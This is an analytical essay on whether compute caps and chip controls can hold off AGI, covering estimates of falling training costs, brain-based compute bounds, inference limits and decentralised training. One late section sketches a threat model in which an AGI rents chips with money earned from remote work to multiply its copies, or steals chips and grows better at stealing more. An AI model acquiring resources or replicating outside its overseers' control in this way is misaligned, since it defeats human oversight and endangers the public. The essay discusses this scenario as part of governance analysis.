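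The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on MIRI's technical governance site. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every two months. The post counts only models that reached some capability level with less compute than any earlier model, draws a trend line for each level and takes a weighted average. For several of the levels, the trend line shows a 16- to 26-fold reduction a year. A commenter on the forum version thought 60-fold was an overestimate, but also that threefold a year was too low for developers who are catching up.

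| Estimate | Annual fall in training compute | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Statistical model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main estimate | 6-fold | 2 to 50 | Statistical model |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, check | 10-fold | 2 to 400 | Direct comparison of models |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 60-fold | | Trend lines at fixed capability |
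| Epoch AI's overall judgement | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | Weighing the published estimates |

Epoch AI's tenfold figure is one person's loosely held best guess, given with an 80% interval. It is meant to include post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training), which the other estimates mostly leave out because companies publish so little about it.

Training efficiency may be improving by less than tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold annual gain would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, although the two have fairly similar designs. In a more direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 and does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, so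 some of the measured improvement may not carry over to real work.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, or about threefold after adjusting for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with the eight-month halving time and with a 2025 guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about fourfold a year. These similar and apparently independent figures support an estimate near threefold a year, but less strongly than they appear to, because the price study measures the cost of running a model, which can fall quickly even if training gets no cheaper.

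### Gains that appear only at large scale

It is hard to list the inventions behind a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the move from the LSTM, the network design that came before the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

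The total gain for small models was still below 100-fold after adding other inventions from the published literature. That is at most about 1.5-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, half the rate that Ho and colleagues found.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch to early transformers accounts for 352-fold, and "Chinchilla" scaling for a further 3.7-fold. Chinchilla scaling splits extra compute equally between larger models and more data, whereas developers had previously favoured larger models. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

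Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped the developers with the most compute more than it has helped small ones. This favors controls, because a group with a few hundred chips would gain less from better methods than the headline rates of algorithmic progress suggest.

The result also affects how much later developers can save compared with the first AGI. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains how a single invention can look like steady progress. If a new method's advantage over an old one grows with scale, the gain measured against the old method rises every year as training runs get bigger, even if nobody invents anything else. The first AGI will presumably already use transformers or something better, so later developers cannot make the same saving by switching to transformers and will benefit only from methods and data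 that appear after it. In the experiments, all the improvements whose value did not depend on scale together gave less than a tenfold gain.

A new design that scales better than the transformer could also work against controls, because it would save the most compute on the capabilities that need the most, and AGI will probably be one of them. The sudden jumps that worry Scher and colleagues could therefore be larger for AGI than for smaller models.

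According to Epoch AI, the largest of the experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the researchers extrapolated from there to 10²³. They took the effect of better data from other studies and left out post-training. The 1.5-fold rate is best treated as the gain from better-understood algorithmic changes in small models, and it could be far too low for modern training as a whole.

### Better data and copying from stronger models

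Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from better data. Early language models learned from largely unfiltered web pages. Developers now spend billions of dollars removing the worst material, choosing the mixture carefully and adding synthetic data, which is text generated by another model to teach particular skills. Better data, unlike an advantage that depends on larger training runs, would explain why capabilities improved over the year before the essay even though training compute grew little.

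Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, can produce especially large savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of a model called BERT and took only 3% of the compute to train. That gain of more than thirtyfold depends on the usual practice of leaving out the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

For this reason, the same technology may get cheaper at different rates under different regimes. Distillation helps a developer match a stronger model, but not surpass the best available teacher. Under a denial regime, the leading states go on to build AGI, and if outsiders can use it, they can train on its outputs, so the fast catch-up rates apply. Under a universal cap that works, there is no AGI to copy, so the compute needed to build the first one should fall more slowly. A treaty based on a threefold rate might therefore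 be reasonably cautious, but a government that expects export controls to keep AGI from others for years should plan for a tenfold rate or more.

A follower can avoid training if somebody publishes a capable enough model. Raschka measures the lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first proprietary model with an equal score. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, was 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which may be more reliable because developers cannot train for them. Even ten months is much less time than most groups would need to gather the hardware for a frontier training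 run.

The leading open-weight models are still too large for home computers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which take up about 800 gigabytes even in a compact four-bit format and would fill the memory of ten H100s. Smaller models later match earlier, larger ones. The roughly 20 billion parameters of gpt-oss-20b take up about 10 gigabytes in the same format and fit on a gaming graphics card, so a hobbyist can now run a model that beats GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

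### Cheaper hardware

Better chips lower the dollar cost of training without changing the number of FLOP required. Pilz and colleagues cite research finding that the performance per dollar of machine-learning GPUs doubled about every two years, or grew about 1.4-fold a year. Support for less precise number formats improved it by up to another factor of ten, but developers can lower precision only a few times before the numbers become too crude to be useful.

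If a given capability takes a third as many FLOP to train each year and each dollar buys 1.4 times as many, the cost in dollars falls about 4.2-fold a year. The cost fell a little more slowly in one early case. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

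Hardware progress affects some limits more than others. Better chips don't change a cap in FLOP or MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which counts computing power, but they lower the price of reaching MIRI's limit. If hardware keeps improving at the historical rate, a cluster at that limit that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $90,000 in 2030. Many more people could then own one legally, and inspectors would have more trouble noticing someone who bought two or three. This is one reason the MIRI draft would restrict chip design as well as training.

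### How long a threshold lasts

These rates can be turned into a lifetime for a cap. Let C₀ be the compute that AGI takes to train with the methods available when the cap begins, C* the largest run the cap allows, and g the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After t years an AGI takes C₀/gᵗ FLOP. The cap stops preventing AGI when this equals C*, and solving for t gives

t = ln(C₀/C*) / ln(g)

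Suppose the first AGI would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train and the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, as in the MIRI treaty. The compute needed would have to fall 1,000-fold before AGI could be trained under the cap. If it falls threefold a year, that would take ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years.

The formula also applies to a secret project that ignores the cap, if C* is the largest run it can hide. A project with a fixed budget can buy more FLOP each year as hardware gets cheaper, so ln(g) becomes ln(g) + ln(1.4). The last column of the table gives the result for a project whose budget buys 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

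| Annual fall in the compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Years until AGI fits under the cap | Years until the secret project can afford AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Small models, Gundlach and colleagues | 17 | 9.2 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 10 | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 1.8 | 1.6 |

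The 10²⁷ figure is only an illustration, and the formula assumes a constant rate and no lower bound on the compute AGI needs. Even under these assumptions, the cap could last anywhere from less than two years to ten, depending on where the rate falls within Epoch AI's 80% interval.

Lowering the cap helps only modestly. A cap of 10²³ FLOP instead of 10²⁴ adds 5.7 years before the training requirement falls below the cap if the requirement falls 1.5-fold a year, 2.1 years if it falls threefold, and one year if it falls tenfold. The requirement then keeps falling at the same rate.

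Restrictions on research change g, which affects every later year. If they slowed the annual fall from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the 10²⁴ FLOP cap would last 12.6 years, twice as long. For a cap to last that long at the threefold rate, governments would have to lower it to 10²¹ FLOP. At the speed in the European Commission's example, one H100 can do a run of that size in 24 days, so enforcing the cap would require monitoring almost every owner of an AI chip. Research restrictions are intrusive and leaky, but even fairly leaky ones might be worth more than a cap a hundred times stricter.

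A cap may itself slow research a little. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Researchers who cannot do large runs would find it harder to tell which ideas work. If the most valuable inventions help only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, some might go unnoticed for years.

Ordinary regulators have a reason to raise their thresholds. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from about 30 at the start of 2027 to over 200 by 2030, because developers keep spending more. The 2030 figure is 61 in its cautious scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. An agency with limited staff would have to handle all of these models or raise the threshold. Raising it makes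 sense if the purpose is to supervise whoever is at the frontier, but preventing a particular capability requires lowering it even as the number of models above it grows, which will be expensive for the agency and unpopular with the companies.

### Why a leader's advantage does not remove the danger

Pilz and colleagues examine the access and performance effects in three groups with constant budgets that can all use the same improvements in hardware and methods. The groups are large investors who advance the frontier, secondary actors such as big companies that are not trying to lead, and compute-limited actors such as academics and hobbyists.

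Large investors are the first to train a model with a given capability. As the cost of training falls, secondary actors and eventually hobbyists can train models with that capability too (the access effect), while large investors move on to more advanced capabilities (the performance effect). The three groups therefore stay in the same order, even though all of them eventually have the original capability.

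In practice the leaders' spending also grows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year. The leaders' lead in compute can therefore widen without delaying anyone else. Suppose a leader trains an AGI with 10²⁷ FLOP and goes on multiplying its training compute by five each year, while a follower never uses more than 10²⁴ FLOP. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year for both, the follower can match the leader's first AGI after 6.3 years. The leader would by then be using about 25 million times as much compute as the follower, up from 1,000 times at the start.

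The leader's extra compute does not delay the follower's AGI. It reduces the danger only if the leader uses its stronger AI to find the follower, stop it, or protect everyone else from what it builds.

Pilz and colleagues expect that, in some fields, a leader in AI could use its more capable models to defend against weaker ones. It could offer security software that detects attacks by weaker models, and could run far more copies of its AI than an attacker. But they doubt that this defense works everywhere. Even a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed.

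The leader can also lose its advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them since has achieved almost nothing. If some dangerous ability has a similar limit, more compute would stop improving the leader's model once it got there, and followers would catch up even if the leader had counted on staying several years ahead.

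### Whether AI speeds up the decline

All these estimates rest mainly on data from years when people did most of the research, but AI now does a growing share of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far of how this affects the pace of progress. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes how a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees.

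METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

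The effect on efficiency is probably larger than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of methods. If overall progress doubles while training compute grows no faster than before, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that it grows 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

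In the formula, this multiplies ln(g) by 2.5 to 3. A threefold annual gain becomes 16- to 27-fold, and the illustrative cap lasts 2.1 to 2.5 years instead of 6.3. This calculation is rough because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks at one company, and better scores on such tasks may overstate progress towards AGI. But it shows how quickly a cap could become obsolete if a treaty limited training without limiting AI-run research.

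Researchers still disagree about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress has sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models such as o1 and R1. Scores for these models have improved two to three times as fast as those for other models. This suggests that a new training method contributed to the acceleration, as well as faster researchers, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025.

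Tadepalli (2026) makes a different objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. If AI made labour ten times as productive and compute stayed the same, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If research compute also grew tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast. Counting the growth in research compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to below half.

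Tadepalli's version is the more hopeful one for compute controls. If AI researchers need many chips to make progress, governments can slow them by limiting the compute that companies spend on experiments, and inspectors already know how to count chips. If AI labour alone is enough for progress, such a limit would slow them much less.

The same disagreement affects forecasts of a runaway acceleration, in which AIs improve the methods for building AIs faster and faster. In the models that Epoch AI reviews, this happens if doubling the total research effort more than doubles efficiency. Some estimates are above that threshold and others are below it. Assuming that past progress was tenfold a year rather than threefold makes a runaway look more likely, but the finding that many gains depend on large training runs makes it look less likely. In an essay that predates METR's assessment, Epoch AI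 was sceptical of a runaway but did not rule it out.

Faster progress inside one company also does not immediately lower costs for everyone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated reason, quoted by METR, was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders will benefit only once such methods leak or others rediscover them, but DeepSeek matched o1 quickly, which suggests that this may not take long.

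## How little computing AGI might need to train and to run

The calculations of how long a cap lasts assume that the compute needed to train an AGI keeps falling, but it has to stop somewhere. If it stops at 10²⁶ FLOP, training an AGI will require a large cluster for a long time, and governments could control it for as long as they can control large clusters. If it stops at 10²² FLOP, a few chips will eventually be enough. The human brain gives some idea of where the limit might be, because it already does what an AGI would have to do.

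### Estimates from the brain

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses four methods to estimate the computing speed required. One method, which the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), counts signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would be enough, according to a summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

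That is the speed needed to run a human-level AI, given the right software. To get a training cost, suppose that the AI has to learn for as long as a person does before becoming an expert, say 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above exactly this size.

An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 7.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the run would take about 350,000 chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $0.7 million. A thousand chips would finish in two weeks.

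Other estimates of the speed needed give very different costs. Byrnes regards 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a conservative upper bound. In early 2023, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second five years after it is first demonstrated. The table assumes the same 10⁹ seconds of learning for each estimate.

| FLOP per second to match a person | Where the figure comes from | H100s to run one copy | FLOP to train | Rental cost of training |
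|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes | 0.13 | 10²³ | $70,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith | 1.3 | 10²⁴ | $0.7 million |
| 10¹⁷ | Top of the range from counting signals | 130 | 10²⁶ | $70 million |
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | Metaculus forecast | 380 | 3 × 10²⁶ | $210 million |

Many large companies could afford even the last of these. The assumption that an AI can learn as efficiently as a person matters much more than the brain's exact speed. Byrnes points out that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain computation as the engineer's next year of work. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has suggested that the same ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If the ratio is 300 million and running an AGI takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, training one takes about 10³¹ FLOP and costs about $7 trillion.

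### Why an AI might learn less efficiently than a child

A child is born with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. An AI developer might have to reproduce some of that inborn structure, either by clever design or with a great deal of extra compute.

Byrnes thinks this matters less than it seems, because the brain's design must fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. V4-Pro's parameters take up about a thousand times as much space. So people can't inherit anything like the contents of a trained model and must learn nearly everything they know. This is a good argument against the idea that babies are born with the knowledge, but it doesn't show that the brain's design is easy to find, since finding even a short program can take an enormous search.

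The other objection is that no known algorithm learns as efficiently as a person. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 20 human lifetimes of brain computation by Carlsmith's estimate, and was not an AGI. A 12-year-old has heard something like 100 million words, while V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens. Vision can't explain the whole gap, because people who are blind from birth grow up just as capable. Developers could close much of the gap in data without saving any compute, because existing techniques for learning from fewer examples tend to use more computing on each one, for instance by having the AI practise inside a simulation it has learned.

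The lifetime calculation is therefore decent evidence that some method could produce an AGI with around 10²⁴ FLOP, but it gives very little evidence about when anyone will find that method.

### Byrnes's case for AGI on ten chips

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, and expects somebody to find it, probably within 5 to 25 years. In this view, language models lack that core, and developers make up for it with huge amounts of compute and engineering. Byrnes reasons from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which the paper describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. People with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which evolution prepared them for.

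Byrnes also thinks that a computer could run the brain's algorithm with less computation than it would need to imitate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which takes orders of magnitude longer. Byrnes allows a factor of about 100 for this difference but doesn't justify it in detail. In 2023 Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AGI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, a few years after people learned how to build one.

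Memory is a weak point in that estimate. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes, which fits on the card. After a reader brought up Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books or more, Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes, which does not fit, but kept the 75% figure. The difference matters little for compute controls, because two H100s can hold that much.

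By 2025 Byrnes was applying the argument to training too, and guessed that training an AGI would take a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. If GPT-4 is the comparison, that is 2 × 10²² FLOP, or about a month on ten H100s at a cost of about $14,000. Byrnes also mentions a single gaming card, but at the speed given for the RTX 4090 the run would take more than seven years, so Byrnes's figure elsewhere of "ten H100s or whatever" is more realistic. MIRI's treaty would not require a cluster of that size to be registered, so inspectors would have no obvious way to know about the run.

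If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the method was public. Knowing the location of every giant data centre would help governments only slightly. They would also get very little warning. Byrnes expects at most two years, and perhaps no time at all, between the method's first impressive results and superintelligence. The dangerous research happens on small models and in published papers, and Byrnes calls regulating it "a hell of an ask".

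Byrnes admits that much of this argument rests on personal opinions about what the brain computes. It also assumes that language models will never become AGI, and the essay compares their usefulness in research to that of ordinary programming tools. That comparison looks out of date given METR's finding that AI has greatly accelerated research at Anthropic. The finding weakens Byrnes's case that AGI must come from a different method, but it also makes it more likely that researchers, who now have much better help, will soon find one that needs little compute.

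### Whether finding such a method takes large experiments

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* that the first version of any new method will probably be inefficient, perhaps needing 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime (10²⁷ FLOP by Carlsmith's figure) to match top experts. Greenblatt expects developers to run it on a very large cluster, because it would be useful there first. Greenblatt also expects that somebody would have used a much bigger machine to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Chess and Go programs, Greenblatt notes, took many years to get from the level of weak human players to that of the best.

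In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes answers that if training takes very little compute, researchers can test ideas quickly and cheaply, so the inefficient stage would be short. Byrnes also argues that, after the transformer, improvements to the learning algorithm itself have increased language models' efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. If so, developers got close to the limit of that method fairly quickly, and might do so again with a new one. Byrnes does not consider the comparison strong evidence.

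Compute controls could slow the search for better methods if those methods are hard to recognise in small experiments. To judge whether hardware restrictions can hold back progress, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate inventions that help disproportionately at high compute from those that help at every scale. Forethought points out that an invention that helps mainly at scale may do no better than a well-tuned older method in a small experiment, even though a clumsy version of it would clearly outperform the older method in a large one.

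Forethought uses the results of Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much a cap on training compute would slow gains in efficiency. Training methods became about 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025, but they would have become only 155 times as efficient if nobody had trained with more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency would then have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7. At those rates, if AGI initially needed 1,000 times as much compute as a cap allowed, efficiency gains would take nearly 11 years to close the gap instead of under 6. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training would work better than MIRI assumed, which weakens the case for also restricting research.

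The transformer is a poor example of an advance that a compute cap would hide. Its advantage over the LSTM was already about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which an H100 can do in little more than a second, so a hobbyist could have noticed it. A cap would probably have hidden the benefit of Chinchilla scaling, which made almost no difference at 10²⁰ FLOP but cut the compute needed at frontier scale by a factor of ten or more. Nobody knows whether a brain-like method would be more like the transformer or Chinchilla scaling in this respect, but Byrnes's version would fit under the cap at every stage of its development.

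A cap might also remove the warning that Greenblatt expects. If the law forbids the inefficient version that takes 10²⁷ FLOP, nobody will see it work. Researchers could keep improving small versions, and the first one to reach AGI might already need so little compute that thousands of groups could copy it. The cap would still have delayed AGI, but governments would have less evidence that it was close.

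### What a small owner could do with an AGI

A model is trained once, but running it also takes compute, which researchers call inference compute. The amount needed rises with the number of copies and how long each one reasons. A group that trains an AGI cheaply may still lack the chips to run many copies or let them reason for long.

Suppose one copy of an AGI needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to work at human speed. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could run about 12 copies, while a company with a million H100s could run about 790,000. If the AGI had to reason for 100 times as long to do the same work, the company could still run nearly 8,000 copies at human speed, but the 16 chips could run only one, at an eighth of human speed.

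In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord considers what would happen if AI improved mainly through this kind of extra reasoning. The first human-level systems might cost more than the people they could replace. A thief who copied a model's weights would save little, because most of the expense would be in running the model, and published weights would matter less for the same reason. Ord has become more cautious about published weights, writing in the October report that the shift would "somewhat" lower the importance of open-weight models. The February version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), lacked that qualification.

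AI research would be particularly hard for an owner with only 16 chips, because the copies of the AGI would have to share those chips with the experiments that test their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, where progress depends on research compute as well as labour, such an owner would improve its AGI much more slowly than a large company could.

This gives limits on hardware an advantage over limits on training runs. A rule against owning more than 16 unregistered H100s restricts what people can run as well as what they can train, whereas a training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has no effect on an AGI already trained with less compute. A training cap can also fail to limit capabilities that come from reasoning. In one of Ord's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference compute, though Ord adds that current techniques often stop helping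 after a certain amount of reasoning.

### When a few copies are enough

A few copies of an AGI might be enough to cause some catastrophes. Ord notes that a malicious user may care about only a handful of tasks, such as working out how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and could use 100,000 times the usual compute on those. Byrnes thinks that one or a few AGIs with von Neumann's scientific ability could probably arrange to have a new pandemic manufactured and released. If so, a limit that leaves a small group with 12 copies is far too loose, and the 790,000 copies on the other side help only if their owners use them for defence. Byrnes doubts that they would, noting that today's governments have plenty of capable people and still haven't banned research that makes viruses more dangerous.

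The amount of compute needed for reasoning can also fall. Developers can distil the results of long reasoning into a new model that answers directly, then repeat the process. Ord says DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. After 40 days of training, it played at a professional level even without searching through possible moves. Ord is unsure whether this would work for language models. The process would take a lot of compute, so large developers would probably do it first, but anyone who obtained the resulting model would need little compute to run it.

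The limit on copies no longer holds if an AGI can get more chips for itself. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a copy costs about $2.50 an hour to run on rented H100s. If it can earn $25 an hour from remote work, it can pay for itself and nine more copies, which can then do the same. The growth would continue until the AGI ran out of paid work or available chips, or until somebody noticed. If it needs 100 times as much reasoning, each copy costs about $250 an hour, and few jobs would pay enough to start the process unless running costs fell.

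An AI could also steal chips instead of paying to rent them. Byrnes argues that the first AI to steal some chips could use them to become better at stealing more. To prevent this, owners would have to secure their chips against an AI that may be better at hacking than their staff, and cloud companies would have to work out which customers were fronts for such an AI. Ord expects checks on customers to become less effective as AI relies more on inference, because many more companies can supply chips for running a model than for training one.

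## Whether training can move out of large data centres

Chip tracking, training caps and threats of sabotage rely on large training runs taking place in large buildings. If developers could get the same result from many small sites joined by ordinary internet connections, inspectors could no longer find a run by looking for a large building. Capping the size of each site would also do less to limit what people could train.

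### Why large runs happen in large buildings

A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses as much electricity as about a million American homes. Nearly all of it turns into heat, so the owner needs rows of chillers and cooling towers, which are hard to disguise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) explains how analysts measure this equipment in satellite images and check it against building permits to estimate how many chips a site holds. Epoch AI used only public sources to track 13 American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the chips delivered worldwide by late 2025.

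Companies build at this scale partly because chips that train a model together must exchange large amounts of data. In data parallelism, a common way to divide the work, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of a batch of training data. They then pool the adjustments they calculated for every parameter, so that all the copies are identical when the next batch starts. This happened about 235,000 times during the training of DeepSeek-V3.

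Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long this would take over home internet connections with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters. Sending and receiving a 32-bit number for each of them takes

2 × (671 × 10⁹) × 32 ÷ (60 × 10⁶) ≈ 7.2 × 10⁵ seconds

or about eight days for a single update. The whole run would take around 5,000 years. Business connections are much faster, but distance adds delays of its own, because signals in optical fibre travel at only two-thirds of the speed of light and lose more time at every junction. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers for these reasons. Epoch AI's 2025 review is more optimistic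 about the technical problem, because developers have learned to train with far less communication.

### How low-communication training works

The main trick is to let the copies of the model drift apart for a while:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, for anything from a few dozen to a few hundred steps, without contacting the others.
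3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved and sends out a compressed version of the change.
4. The sites average these changes and add the average to the model they started from. The result is the starting point for the next round.

If θ stands for the parameters at the start of a round and θᵣ for those that site r has reached by the end of its local training, the update is

θ_new = θ + α × average of (θᵣ − θ)

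where α sets how far to move. With α = 1 and no compression, the new model is simply the average of all the copies.

DiLoCo, a method of this kind published in 2023, worked with up to 500 local steps a round and lost only a little quality, which reduces traffic by up to 500-fold. Compression reduces it further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that participants trained together over the internet. Each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. It kept a running total of what it had not sent and added this to the next round, so that small changes were eventually sent too. This made each message more than 146 times smaller. With 30 local steps a round, total traffic was over 4,000 times less than if every participant had sent every change at every step.

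However, the copies spend part of their time moving in directions that the others would have corrected, and this gets worse as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. That is a serious handicap in a race, but less of an obstacle to somebody who only wants to reach a given capability eventually. Better methods would make up for it in about 20 months if they reduce the compute needed threefold a year, and in nine months if they reduce it tenfold.

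Training split across a few large sites can perform almost as well as conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy was 64.1% with the paper's method and 64.4% with conventional training. In a simulation of eight data centres, the method cut the bandwidth they needed from 198 gigabits per second to 0.84.

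### Companies that link their own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that policy debates often confuse distributed training with decentralised training. In distributed training, such as Google's, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community of volunteers pools its hardware without a central authority. Both use the same methods but create very different problems for a regulator.

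Distributed training is already normal at the frontier. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, although neither has published the distances between them. Developers spread training across sites mainly because few places can supply several gigawatts of electricity to one customer. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with spare capacity. The sites would train in the conventional way, synchronising after every batch, about every five seconds. The network would need 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. It would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

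Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because these are simpler to run. Its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. According to *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), Meta credits a gigawatt-scale cluster with making its Muse models possible. Meanwhile, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that join data centres in different regions.

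None of this makes the owners much harder to monitor. The sites in Epoch AI's plan would draw 300 to 800 megawatts each, so each would still be visible from space, and laying the fibre would mean digging trenches across several states. Transformer reports that Heim and Pilz consider fears about distributed training overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a frontier model, however they spread it out. A government can track what those companies buy. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of computing power, and could share that information.

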